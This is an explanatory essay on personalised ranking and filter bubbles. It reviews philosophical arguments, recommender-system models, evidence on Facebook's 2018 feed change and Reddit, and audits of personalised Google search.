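Website owners were already adapting to shared rankings through search engine optimisation and link campaigns. The philosopher Lawrence Hinman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summed up their situation by adapting a Latin phrase to mean "to be is to be indexed on Google".

When rankings are personal, producers no longer compete for places on a single list. They might write for a niche that the system can now find for them, or for whatever reaction it weighs most heavily. Pariser predicted that advertisers would send out robots to befriend people as it became harder to reach everyone by broadcasting. He had received a Facebook friend request from what appeared to be a young woman, but her face was computer-generated and a company had created the profile to collect his personal information. One friend request is weak evidence for his prediction, though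 the incentive he described is real.

If producers do adapt, opting out of profiling gives only partial protection. Suppose a newspaper rewrites its headlines to win reshares. Ruth has switched to a feed without profiling, but she gets the same headlines as Omar. An experiment comparing the two would find no difference in how headlines are written, but this would not be evidence against the claim that producers adapt. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare whole markets, or the same producers before and after a change in ranking.

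The change could also be for the better. A specialist in a rare disease has more reason to write if personal rankings can show her work to interested readers.

### Lost checkability

When a shared list contains an error, everyone who looks at it has a chance to catch it. Suppose one person in a thousand knows enough to recognise a particular false article. If 100,000 people see it, about a hundred of them could report it. If a personal ranking shows it to only 50 people, the chance that any of them can recognise it is about 5 per cent. The chance would be lower if the system had picked those 50 because they tend to believe such articles.

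In *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, de Villiers-Botha explains the philosopher Thomas Simpson's 2012 account of what makes a search engine good for acquiring knowledge. On his account, someone who searches a topic without knowing what they will find is using the engine in place of an expert who can point to good sources. The results should therefore be relevant and quick to find, with trustworthy sources near the top. They should also be objective. Simpson imagined a search for important philosophers that listed all the Germans first and all the French last. Every page might be accurate, but someone who read only the top results would conclude that France had produced no important philosophers.

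He argued that personalisation can do this differently to each person. One searcher might learn only about the Germans and another only about the French, so both would end up with true beliefs but a poor understanding of the subject. He recommended that serious enquirers turn personalisation off, and he thought there was an initial case for regulation because objectivity is a public good.

*Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), an Institute of Network Cultures blog post with the same title as his article, replied that good informants often tailor what they tell people. Someone who asks a passer-by for a restaurant means one nearby, and a beginner needs a simpler source than an expert does. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case with its "Librarian", a model of a good search engine that uses what is known about a reader,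 much as Samuel Green wanted librarians to do in 1876.

However, librarians can explain their suggestions, whereas search engines rarely state their assumptions, which was the blog post's main complaint. In its example, two neighbours who know nothing about a civil rights leader search for the leader's name. One has a racist housemate, whose browsing has shifted that neighbour's results towards white supremacist sites. If the engine displayed its assumptions as extra search terms, the neighbour could delete them. This seems better than banning all tailoring, though the post acknowledged that an engine could hardly tell someone it had chosen a result because they were racist.

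Miller and Record argue that secret filtering can leave a person's beliefs unjustified. They hold that a belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, which includes checking, as far as she can, whether her information is biased or incomplete. The checks she can make depend on her tools. For example, once photo-finish cameras were available, judging a close sprint by eye was no longer good enough. A secret filter removes a possible check, because a searcher can't find out what it left out. If she had no other sources, her belief could fail to be justified through no fault of her own. But she can usually open a newspaper or look at a friend's profile page directly, and she is at fault if she doesn't.

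Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reject the starting point. They hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, so any duty to look for more is moral or practical. On that view, Ruth's belief can be fully justified even if a filter has hidden all the evidence against it. Miller and Record answer with the case of a young physicist who is too busy admiring his own theory to hear a colleague's criticism. His evidence hasn't changed, but they think he is no longer justified in believing the theory. The disagreement is partly about what "justified" means, and both sides could accept that the hidden evidence might have changed Ruth's mind.

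De Villiers-Botha objects to putting so much responsibility on users. People who follow the usual advice to check a social media post will probably do so on Google, where the results may be personalised too. She argues that ordinary users who don't know this, and can't realistically avoid Google, are often not to blame for the false beliefs they pick up. She also thinks Simpson trusted Google's motives too much. He assumed that a company funded by advertising would want to give searchers reliable results, but she argues that it may gain more from giving them what they want.

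Much of this argument is about secrecy, but a shared ranking can be just as secret. With personalisation, people also can no longer rely on one another to notice a problem. Miller and Record mentioned a proposal for two search buttons, one personalised and one not. Google's "Try without" link now does something similar, but Ruth still can't see Omar's results.

### The politics of a shared ranking

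The shared lists that personalisation replaced were never neutral. Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically favoured some sites, and some types of site, over others, partly by design and partly by accident. They doubted that the market would correct this. It might not, since people rarely complain about a page they have never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alejandro Diaz, who found that large companies such as Amazon and eBay tended to have the highest PageRank scores, while millions of ordinary pages had among the lowest.

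The American legal scholar Eric Goldman argued in 2008 that personalisation would end the "winner takes all" effect, because a search term would have several top results instead of one. Suppose a million people search for running shoes and 30 per cent click on the first result. Under a shared ranking, one shop gets 300,000 visits. If personal rankings put a different shop first for each of ten equal groups, each shop gets 30,000.

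In that example, personalisation spreads power among the shops, which benefits the nine that used to lose. The search company keeps its power because it still ranks the results for all one million people. It can now also favour a partner in one group's results only, and the other groups would have no way of noticing.

Personalisation also changes how biases add up. A bias in a shared ranking pushes everyone in the same direction, which could matter a great deal in a close election. Personal rankings that lean in different directions may partly cancel out overall, but they could also drive groups further apart. People therefore have reason to prefer personal rankings if they mainly fear manipulation from the centre, or a shared ranking if they mainly fear division.

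*Does Google shape what we know?* argues, against Introna and Nissenbaum, that search engines only channel people's attention, while other sources supply the content and users determine the outcome. But channelling matters a lot when few desktop users look past the first six or seven results, as Coghlan and colleagues report. The distinction between channelling attention and supplying content also fits AI assistants poorly, because they write the answer themselves.

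### Three meanings of "filter bubble"

Some evidence calls into question whether filter bubbles exist and how much they matter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles* (Miotto, Wan and Votta, 2025). Part of the conflict arises because researchers use the term for different things. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, May 2026) identified 116 relevant studies and analysed 40 of them closely. It found that researchers looked for filter bubbles in three places: what a system recommends, what people do with the recommendations, and what people come to prefer.

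Suppose that over six months the share of sport in Omar's feed rises from half to four-fifths. He scrolls further but still reads his usual two political articles a day, and a questionnaire shows that his interest in politics hasn't changed. A study of his feed would find a filter bubble, but studies of his reading and his preferences would not. All three would be correct because they define "filter bubble" differently, and a reviewer who called the evidence "mixed" would only be reporting that difference in definition. A study might also find strong divergence between users without any narrowing, if Ruth and Omar both had varied feeds but saw different items.

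Albert and colleagues chose their 40 studies to illustrate the variety of approaches, so the sample can't show how common each one is. Some conflicts between studies are also about the facts rather than the wording, as when two studies measure the same thing on the same platform and get opposite results.

People also use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. Gladstone introduced Pariser's book as an argument that the internet was forcing people into echo chambers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separated the two ideas in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In what he calls an epistemic bubble, people don't hear certain voices, often without anyone intending it. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders every day but have learned to distrust them.

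Someone in a bubble may change her mind as soon as she reads the article she had missed. But people in an echo chamber have often been warned that outsiders will attack the group with lies, so to them the same article seems to confirm the warning.

A ranking can easily create a bubble by leaving things out. It is less obvious how it could create an echo chamber, where people learn to distrust outsiders, although ranking by engagement might promote speakers who encourage that distrust. Evidence that most people's feeds contain opposing views therefore counts against the narrowing claim but is only weak evidence about echo chambers. Adding more opposing posts could help readers who had missed them, but could deepen distrust among readers who had learned to expect lies.

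## Models and field evidence on what personal ranking does to everyone's information

When a platform ranks items by clicks, each reader's choices help decide what later readers see. Bestseller lists work in a similar way, but a personal feed also uses each reader's profile to determine whose choices affect what that reader sees. If publishers and others who post notice which items reach an audience, the ranking may also change what they make. Researchers have mostly studied these effects with mathematical models and simulations, since they can rarely rerun a whole platform under a different ranking.

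### A small lead that grows

A news site has two equally good articles and ranks the one with more clicks first. In each round, half the readers click on the top article and the other half split evenly between the two, so the top article gets 75 of every 100 clicks.

The readers fall into two groups, and 100 from each arrive in every round. At the start, A leads by 51 clicks to 49 in the first group, and B leads by 52 to 48 in the second. The site can rank by total clicks, which puts B ahead by 101 to 99, or it can rank separately for each group using only that group's clicks.

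| Clicks on A and B | One count for everyone | First group's own count | Second group's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 and 101 | 51 and 49 | 48 and 52 |
| After round 1 | 149 and 251 | 126 and 74 | 73 and 127 |
| After round 2 | 199 and 401 | 201 and 99 | 98 and 202 |
| After round 3 | 249 and 551 | 276 and 124 | 123 and 277 |

With one count, B's lead grows from two clicks to 302, though B is no better than A. With separate counts, each group's clicks become just as lopsided, but in opposite directions, and the totals for the whole site are 399 and 401. The leads grow because the site ranks by clicks, which it could do without profiles. Separating the groups changes who reads what, but if both groups had started with a slight lean towards A, separate counts would have produced the same list for everyone.

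Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, analysed a process much like this one. In their simplest model, similar customers arrive one at a time, and each buys either a white product or a black one. The system recommends whichever product has sold more to this group. Call *p* the chance that a customer would have picked white unprompted, and *r* the chance that a customer takes the recommendation. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

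- *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while white is ahead
- *p*(1 − *r*) while white is behind

White's share of sales eventually settles at one of these two values. If 90 per cent of customers would have picked white on their own and a quarter follow recommendations, white always ends up ahead, with about 93 per cent of sales. If 70 per cent would have picked white and half follow recommendations, early luck decides whether white ends up with 85 per cent of sales or 35 per cent, and it gets the lower share about 27 per cent of the time.

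Recommendations don't always concentrate sales in this model. If 60 per cent of buyers would have picked white and a quarter of buyers follow recommendations, white's share can settle at 70 per cent or at 45 per cent, and a 45 to 55 split is more even than the original 60 to 40.

Everyone in the group gets the same recommendation, so the model represents a shared ranking among similar people. For more realism, Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market with 50 customers, 50 products and working versions of common recommendation systems. The customers began by knowing most of the mainstream products and a few that suited their own tastes. A recommendation told a customer about a product and made them more likely to buy it.

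They measured aggregate diversity by how evenly sales are spread, and found that it can fall while individual diversity rises. For example, if four people each read only their own local news site, each site has a quarter of the reading. If a recommender then leads everyone to do at least half their reading on the first site, three of the four people read two sites instead of one. But the first site's share rises from 25 per cent to 62.5, and each of the others drops to 12.5. So people may be right that recommendations help them discover things, even if they are all discovering the same things.

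This happens partly because a system that relies on past sales can't recommend a product that has hardly sold, even to someone it would suit. Some companies rank popular products lower to correct for this, but in the simulations that wasn't always enough to increase diversity.

The result depends on what the recommender replaces. Fleder and Hosanagar compared a recommender with no recommendations, but noted that diversity can increase if it replaces a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more. A later trial on Spotify found the reverse of their pattern, with less variety for each listener and more across listeners.

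### Retraining on clicks that the system shaped

Platforms regularly retrain their systems on new clicks, which earlier recommendations have influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the effect of this on 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user repeatedly chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked. Users would choose the second-ranked item over the first only if they expected to like it about 1.7 times as much.

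They tried several ways of ranking items, including by overall popularity, by how well items' tags matched users' interests, and by collaborative filtering. They compared each with an ideal system that knew every user's true tastes. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If Ruth and Omar have each read ten articles and five are the same, the score is 5/15, or one third.

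When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommendation systems only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems at every step, users became more alike than their tastes justified, and the effect grew with each cycle without making the recommendations correspondingly more useful. Users who benefited least from a system also tended to make choices most like those of their nearest match. This fits the idea that such systems serve people with unusual tastes badly, by treating them as if they had someone else's tastes.

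Among randomly paired users, the popularity ranking, which showed everyone the same list, made users most alike. Matching by interests had the smallest effect, though similarity still exceeded the ideal level. This suggests that personalisation was not the main cause of the similarity, since personal rankings should otherwise have had the largest effect.

The simulation assumed that users already knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them before choosing it, so a recommendation had little to add. This limits what can be concluded about usefulness, because a reader who has never heard of most of the articles on offer has more to gain.

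The loop may also be avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data to account for what the system had shown people, a correction much like the one that would have kept Omar's feed from filling with sport. This made the recommendations more useful and users less alike. They also warned that researchers who test a new system on clicks from an old one will tend to favour systems that resemble the old one.

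Newer simulations use language models to play the users. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 200 users, with tastes that a language model had summarised from real people's histories with films and books. The users responded to recommendations for eight rounds, and the recommender system retrained after each round. The researchers ran every system twice, once telling the users to look beyond their usual tastes and once telling them to rely on the recommendations.

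In one comparison, making users more exploratory slowed the loss of variety more than switching to a different recommendation model did. This suggests that users' behaviour can matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, the researchers set these users' activity and appetite for variety to the highest level, and few real people are that active and exploratory.

Feng and colleagues also reported that adding a little randomness to recommendations did not help people escape a filter bubble. This may partly reflect how they measured escape. Their score divides the number of categories shown to users who explore by the number shown to users who rely on the system, and a higher score means easier escape. If explorers see twelve categories and the others eight, the score is 1.5. Adding random items from two new categories to both lists gives everyone more variety but lowers the score to 1.4.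 A completely random system should score about 1, as should a system that ignores every attempt to explore.

### Likes, shares and the missing middle

Platforms count likes and shares as well as clicks, and the people who like and share are not a random sample of readers. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a model based on this difference.

People in the model want to know a quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial estimates form a bell curve around the truth, so most are close and a few are far off on either side. News items vary around the truth in the same way. Readers can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but they have to click to find out how far to that side it is.

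Most readers prefer items from their own side, while the rest prefer the other side or don't mind. All of them are more likely to click on items near the top. For an item in place *r* on a list of *M* items, the reader's preference is multiplied by

β^((*M* − *r*)/*M*)

where β is between 1 and 2. By this formula, the top item gets less than twice the clicks of an equally appealing item at the bottom. (The paper's text describes β as the advantage of moving up a single place, which would be a much stronger effect.)

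After clicking, some readers "highlight" the item, meaning they like or share it. They do this only if the item is close to their own estimate, and people with extreme views do it more often. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a reader is someone who highlights is zero at the exact centre, 39 per cent at one standard deviation from it, and 86 per cent at two.

The platform then ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's total, and a click followed by a highlight, such as a share, adds 1 + η, where the platform chooses η. A moderate article might get 100 clicks and 5 shares, and an extreme one 60 clicks and 20 shares. If η is 0, the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. If η is 5, the extreme article leads by 160 to 125. It then moves up the list, more people see it, and some of them share it too.

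In the long run, clicks on items at position *y* on the scale are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

Here *f*(*y*) is how common such items are, and μ(*y*) is how many highlights they attract. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, which is greatest near the truth. As η grows, clicks follow the highlights more closely, and these are concentrated on either side of the truth. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". To derive the formula, they assumed that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, and their simulations are consistent with this.

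In the model, misinformation is the average distance between the truth and what people click on, and polarisation is the gap between what the two sides read. The simulations raise η from 0 to 100, first with extreme users sharing more and then with everyone equally likely to share.

| Who likes and shares | Polarisation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with extreme views | rises from 1.8 to 2.8 | rises from 2.4 to 3.6 |
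| Everyone, at the same rate | falls from 1.8 to 1.3 | falls from 2.4 to 1.7 |

Engagement rises in both cases, which gives the platform a reason to choose a high weight. But when everyone shares at the same rate, most shares come from the crowded middle of the scale, and these push accurate items up the list. The harm therefore depends on who shares. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than ten million American Facebook users, which Bakshy and colleagues published in 2015. Shares of political and other serious news clustered at the two ends of the political scale, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. Under this model, giving more weight to shares would do harm in politics but could improve a list of restaurant reviews.

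The model also places the truth in the middle of public opinion, so extreme views are always wrong. This assumption may be reasonable for some questions, but a minority is sometimes right. If most people were wrong about a new medicine and a few doctors kept sharing the evidence, extra weight on shares could bring readers closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the line between the two sides lies far from the truth, and they don't model a public that is mostly wrong.

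### What personalisation adds to the model

So far everyone in the model sees the same list. Germano and colleagues then let the platform guess each person's side from past behaviour and keep a separate ranking for each side. They vary how much the other side's clicks and highlights count in each ranking. If the other side's count fully, the two rankings are identical, and if they don't count at all, each ranking depends only on the clicks and highlights of its own side.

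Making the lists more separate increases engagement and polarisation, whichever group does most of the sharing, but has almost no effect on misinformation. Suppose the truth is 0 and Ruth used to read an item at −2, from the other side. Her personal ranking replaces it with one at +2, from her own side. The new item is as far from the truth as the old one, but the two sides now read fewer of the same items.

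In this model, extra weight on likes and shares can make people less well informed even without profiles, while profiles mainly divide them. But the profile is very crude because it records only which side someone is on. A system that also recorded how strongly people held their views might show moderate articles to moderate readers, which could change the result.

Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable without requiring officials to judge what is true. The tax would make sense for political news but not for subjects on which people of all views share equally, so someone would have to decide which subjects it covers.

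### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, when its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave more weight to shares, comments and reactions, and less to clicks. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, said that news would get "less distribution" if people read it without discussing or sharing it.

Germano and colleagues looked for the update's effects in opinion surveys. In Italy, they used 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the update. Relative to the others, the internet users became about five percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre. Before the update, 36 per cent of all respondents had done so. The difference became clear from the third month.

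The internet users also grew somewhat warmer towards their own side and more hostile to the other, relative to everyone else. This effect is about 0.9 of a standard deviation in the paper's text but about 0.1 in its table. A more direct comparison, between Facebook users and people who used other social media, drew on 11,234 survey responses in the United States from 2016 to 2019. Facebook users became four to seven percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a starting level of 19 per cent in the sample.

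These comparisons fit the model, but several other explanations remain possible. The Italian survey asked about the internet, not Facebook specifically. Italy also held an election in March 2018, though the result held without the months around it. The American surveys were few and irregular, so it is hard to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand.

The surveys also can't separate the effects of engagement ranking from those of personalisation, because the update changed both. It counted interactions between people who weren't friends at 0.3 to 0.5 of their normal value, so a user's friends had more influence on the feed. The survey answers can't show whether Facebook was spreading different posts from the same supply or people had started writing different posts.

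### How ranking might change what people make

In Germano and colleagues' model, the supply of news doesn't respond to the ranking. The same is true of the products in Fleder and Hosanagar's model and the items in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Chaney and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that companies such as Netflix and Amazon, which use data on customers' behaviour to decide what to produce, might eventually change the range of things people can choose from.

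The central argument of *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) is that ranking gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and the people who post see which ones spread and make more like them. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

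Selection can quickly change the mix of posts without any reader becoming angrier or changing an opinion. Suppose one post in ten is angry, and angry posts reach twice as many people as calm ones. If people who post copy what they see succeeding, in proportion to its reach, angry posts make up 18 per cent of the total after one round, 31 per cent after two and 47 per cent after three.

Selection would probably be slower in practice. Local newspapers and health services post partly for reasons unrelated to reach, and some writers don't check their audience figures. Readers may also tire of anger, which would shrink its advantage as it became more common.

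Clementson uses the argument to explain why experiments on feeds seem to conflict. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 American election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X's algorithmic feed shifted some opinions. In Clementson's view, the supply of information can suffer serious damage even when the effects on individual readers are weak or mixed.

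Pappalardo and colleagues note that the control group in an experiment on recommenders is still affected by the choices of users who receive the recommendations. Comparing the two groups therefore can't reveal a change in the whole supply, as with the rewritten headlines that Ruth and Omar both saw.

This makes the argument hard to confirm or refute. If an experiment finds no effect on readers, someone can always reply that the effect is on writers. Clementson's article is a commentary, so the case depends on whether researchers can observe producers responding.

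### Evidence about publishers

Facebook's 2018 update gave publishers a clear incentive to post content that users would reshare. According to an internal company paper quoted by Germano and colleagues, the new system put no value on whether a user would like a post from the *New York Times* or Donald Trump. Such pages could raise their scores only by "posting content that you might reshare" so that friends would react to it or pass it on. Facebook's staff therefore understood what kind of post the ranking would reward. The paper doesn't record how many publishers changed their output as a result.

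A study by Braghieri and colleagues (2025) gives some idea of how far publishers had adapted to demand on Facebook. Politically extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares there. Yet the articles publishers produced were, taken together, much less extreme than the ones people shared heavily. If publishers had cared only about reach on Facebook, they would presumably have produced more of the extreme kind. They may have had other readers and standards to consider, or may still have been adapting, and a comparison at one point in time can't show which.

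There is also some evidence that the effects reach people who don't use social media. Germano and colleagues cite Hatte and colleagues (2021) and Cagé and colleagues (2022) on how social media affects traditional news outlets. If Facebook's update changed what newspapers and television covered, it also affected the Italians who avoided the internet. The survey comparison would then understate the update's full effect, because it measures only the difference between the two groups.

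### Engagement with and without a profile on Reddit

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated how much a post's position affects the number of comments it receives in Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and argue about news articles. Moehring used a public copy of Reddit's code to reconstruct the score that orders the posts. When one post's score edges past another's, the two swap places even though their scores are almost equal, so a sudden jump in comments must come mainly from the new position. Moving from second place to first increased a post's comments by 43.6 per cent. Gains were smaller further down the ranking.

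Position has a much stronger effect here than Germano and colleagues' formula allows, although comments and clicks may respond differently to position. This effect also gives anyone who wants an audience a good reason to learn what reaches the top.

Moehring then estimated which users comment on which kinds of article, and calculated what would happen under rankings that Reddit did not use. One ranked posts by each user's predicted engagement, and another by predicted engagement across all users. These two rankings have the same objective and differ only in whether they use a user's profile. Facebook's update did not isolate that difference.

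The personalised version gained only about 2 per cent more engagement than the shared one. It also widened the gap between users in the credibility of the articles they saw. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to see such articles, while people who favoured less credible publishers saw even more from those publishers. Both versions slightly increased the average share of negative comments, but the personalised one made users differ more in how negative their comments were.

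Removing the user's profile did not meaningfully improve the quality of what people engaged with when the ranking was still optimised for engagement. Adding publisher credibility to the objective of a personalised ranking, however, raised the average user's share of engagement with highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduced total engagement by 2 per cent. Maximising credibility reduced total engagement by 5 per cent. Laws that let people opt out of profiling, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, may therefore improve the quality of information less than changing what the ranking is optimised for.

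These calculations are based on observed behaviour, and nobody on Reddit received the personalised feed. They cover people who comment, who may differ from those who only read, and they use ratings of each publisher's credibility, not the accuracy of each article. They also assume that ranking doesn't change what people post. If people who post respond to ranking as Clementson expects, rewarding credibility would lead them to post more articles from credible publishers, and the improvement could be larger than 6.8 points.

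## Audits of personalised search

Moehring had to calculate what a personalised ranking would do on Reddit, because Reddit wasn't using one. Google has personalised some searches since the mid-2000s, so researchers outside the company can run real queries and compare the results, a test called an audit. Most audits of search test the divergence claim, that people who ask the same thing get different answers.

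Comparing a few people's screens doesn't settle the matter. Pariser's two friends got different results for "BP". But when the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people to search for the same topics for an article in Slate, their results were very similar, according to Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*

### Telling personalisation from noise

Two people can type the same words and get different results for reasons unrelated to their profiles, such as changes to the index or differences between data centres. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues noted in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper) that search engines also guess a user's location from the computer's IP address and run trials in which some users get an altered page.

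One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included its shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. This carry-over disappeared after about ten minutes, so they left 11 minutes between queries.

To control for the other causes, they ran each query from all their accounts at the same moment, sent it to the same Google address, and used neighbouring internet addresses unless they were testing location. They also set up two identical accounts that did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. Suppose the results from these two accounts differ at 5 per cent of positions on the page, and a third account, identical except for age, gets results that differ from theirs at 17 per cent. Age then accounts for about 12 percentage points.

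Auditors also have to decide how to measure the difference between two lists of results. The Jaccard index, which Chaney and colleagues used for their simulated users, is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, and it ignores order. Kendall's tau compares order. It is the share of result pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

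Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the page, where people click most. It compares the first results, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) × (number of shared results in the top *d*) / *d*

The sum runs over every depth *d*. The researcher chooses *p*, between 0 and 1, and a lower *p* puts more of the weight on the first few results. Identical lists score 1, so 1 − RBO measures how different two lists are.

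Suppose two people get the same ten links, with only two neighbouring links swapped:

| Links swapped | Jaccard index | Kendall's tau | 1 − RBO, *p* = 0.938 | 1 − RBO, *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 0.96 | 0.062 | 0.300 |
| Ninth and tenth | 1 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Published audits have used both values of *p*. The same swap at the top of the page looks almost five times as large with one value as with the other, so a higher figure in one audit doesn't necessarily mean that the search engine personalised its results more.

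### The first large audit

Hannák and colleagues ran their tests in autumn 2012 and spring 2013. They paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users two dollars each to run 80 searches through the researchers' server. Each search triggered the same search from two fresh accounts with almost no history. The real users' results differed from the fresh accounts' more often than the fresh accounts' differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Hannák and colleagues describe these figures as the share of results that differ because of personalisation.

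When the researchers examined the most personalised results, they found that most of the personalisation on Google was based on location, especially in searches for company names. Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalised queries, and "what is gout" was among the least. The participants' searches all reached Google from the same internet address, yet many of them got results for their own areas, so Google was presumably using location data stored in their accounts or cookies. Showing people nearby shops is very different from the political isolation that Pariser feared.

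The set-up may also have affected the figure of 11.7 points. For technical reasons, the participants searched Google over an unencrypted connection, while the fresh accounts used an encrypted one. In a pilot test, two identical encrypted browsers got almost the same links (a Jaccard index of 0.998), while an unencrypted browser got slightly different ones (0.95). The difference in connection could therefore have raised the figure a little, but it could also have lowered it, because Google turned off some kinds of personalisation for unencrypted searches.

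To find out which attributes mattered, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. They ran 120 queries a day from each account for 30 days.

| Attribute tested | Effect on Google's results |
|---|---|
| Signed in, compared with no cookies | same links, with about two in a different place |
| Location, in ten US states | typically one link different |
| Browser and operating system | none beyond noise |
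| Age and gender given in the account | none beyond noise |
| Past searches, clicks and browsing | none beyond noise |

On Bing, too, only cookies and location had a measurable effect. One test was designed especially closely around Pariser's account of how a bubble forms. Ten accounts on each search engine searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on one assigned outlet, such as Fox News, whenever it appeared. After 30 days, the assigned outlets ranked about as high for these accounts as for an account that never clicked on anything.

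Political queries were still the most personalised on both engines. The first result was fairly stable. It changed on 5 per cent of Google's personalised pages, usually by swapping places with the second. Everyone saw the same boxes of news stories within the search results.

Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect personalisation but not rule it out, because Google might have used attributes or queries they hadn't tested. Their artificial accounts were also only a few weeks old, whereas a real user may have years of searches and email.

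### Three audits of political searches

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, ran their searches in people's own browsers. In the month after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they recruited 187 Americans to install an extension that ran each query in two windows at once, a normal one with the person's cookies and a private one without them. The two sets of results differed relatively little. The difference was 19.3 per cent larger for people signed in to Google, and 37.6 per cent larger on the day after the inauguration than on the last day of the study.

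The amount of personalisation was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. This is limited evidence against a political filter bubble, because the measure captures how much the results change but not in which direction. If cookies moved a left-wing site up one person's page and a right-wing site up another's, both people would have the same score. The researchers also had no second private window to measure noise, so part of the small difference they found may be noise.

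In Germany, volunteers donated their search results in the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017. Six state media authorities commissioned the project (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), and the news site Spiegel Online helped publicise it. People installed a browser plug-in 4,384 times. It searched Google at fixed times of day for seven parties and nine leading politicians. The plug-in ran so many searches that searches for two of the less prominent politicians visibly rose on Google Trends.

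Krafft and colleagues compared the users' lists in pairs. The lists averaged about nine links. Two users' lists for the same politician differed by fewer than two links on average, and lists for the same party usually differed by no more than about four. The biggest difference was for the CSU, a party that stands only in Bavaria. The differences shrank when the researchers compared only users in Berlin, and shrank again when they removed links to regional pages.

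The project had no control accounts, so these differences combine personalisation with location and noise. Krafft and colleagues therefore described them as the room for personalisation, an upper limit on its effect. The differences still show that Google's profiles of the donors changed fewer than two links in nine, on average, in results about politicians.

But the average difference between users can be small even if a few of them see very different results. Suppose 95 users out of 100 get the same nine links, and the other five get nine completely different ones. Fewer than one in ten of the possible pairs of users would include someone from each group, so the average difference would be less than one link. The donors had also volunteered, many after reading about the project in the news, and may not have included the people most likely to be in such a group.

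The third audit used artificial users with much longer histories. For *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021), economists at the University of St. Gallen and the London School of Economics ran 150 bots, programs that browse like people, in 25 American cities from October 2020 to February 2021. A third of the bots behaved like Democrats, a third like Republicans and a third like people with no party. Each partisan bot had a list of ten partisan websites, visited three to five of them a day, and ran partisan searches. All the bots also searched for the same election-related terms every day, without signing in.

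The results varied more than in the earlier audits. The average Jaccard index was 0.58, which means that two bots typically shared about six results out of eight. No two bots were identical, so location and noise also affected this figure. More direct evidence of personalisation was that bots that had visited their favourite sites more often saw more of those sites on their first page of results. Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect of browsing history eight years earlier. Google may have changed in the meantime, or the longer and more realistic histories may have revealed an effect that the earlier test missed.

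Google did not generally favour sites that shared the bot's ideology. The familiar sites that moved onto the first page were mostly popular ones near the political centre, since fringe sites were very unlikely to reach it. Someone who reads one large newspaper might therefore see more of that newspaper in search results, which narrows their range of sources but doesn't necessarily make those sources more partisan.

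A bot's city affected the political slant of its search results more than its browsing did. Bots in Democratic cities got more liberal results than bots in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed them local news sites. This might reinforce the views of people who agree with their neighbours, but a conservative in a liberal city would get more liberal results, which is the opposite of a filter bubble.

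### DuckDuckGo's claim and Google's reply

The strongest claim that Google puts people in filter bubbles came from DuckDuckGo, a competitor that promises not to track its users and so had a commercial interest in the result. DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* describes how 87 American volunteers searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 24 June 2018. Among the 76 on desktop computers, 57 to 92 per cent, depending on the query, saw a page of results that no other participant saw, even when they were signed out and using a private window.

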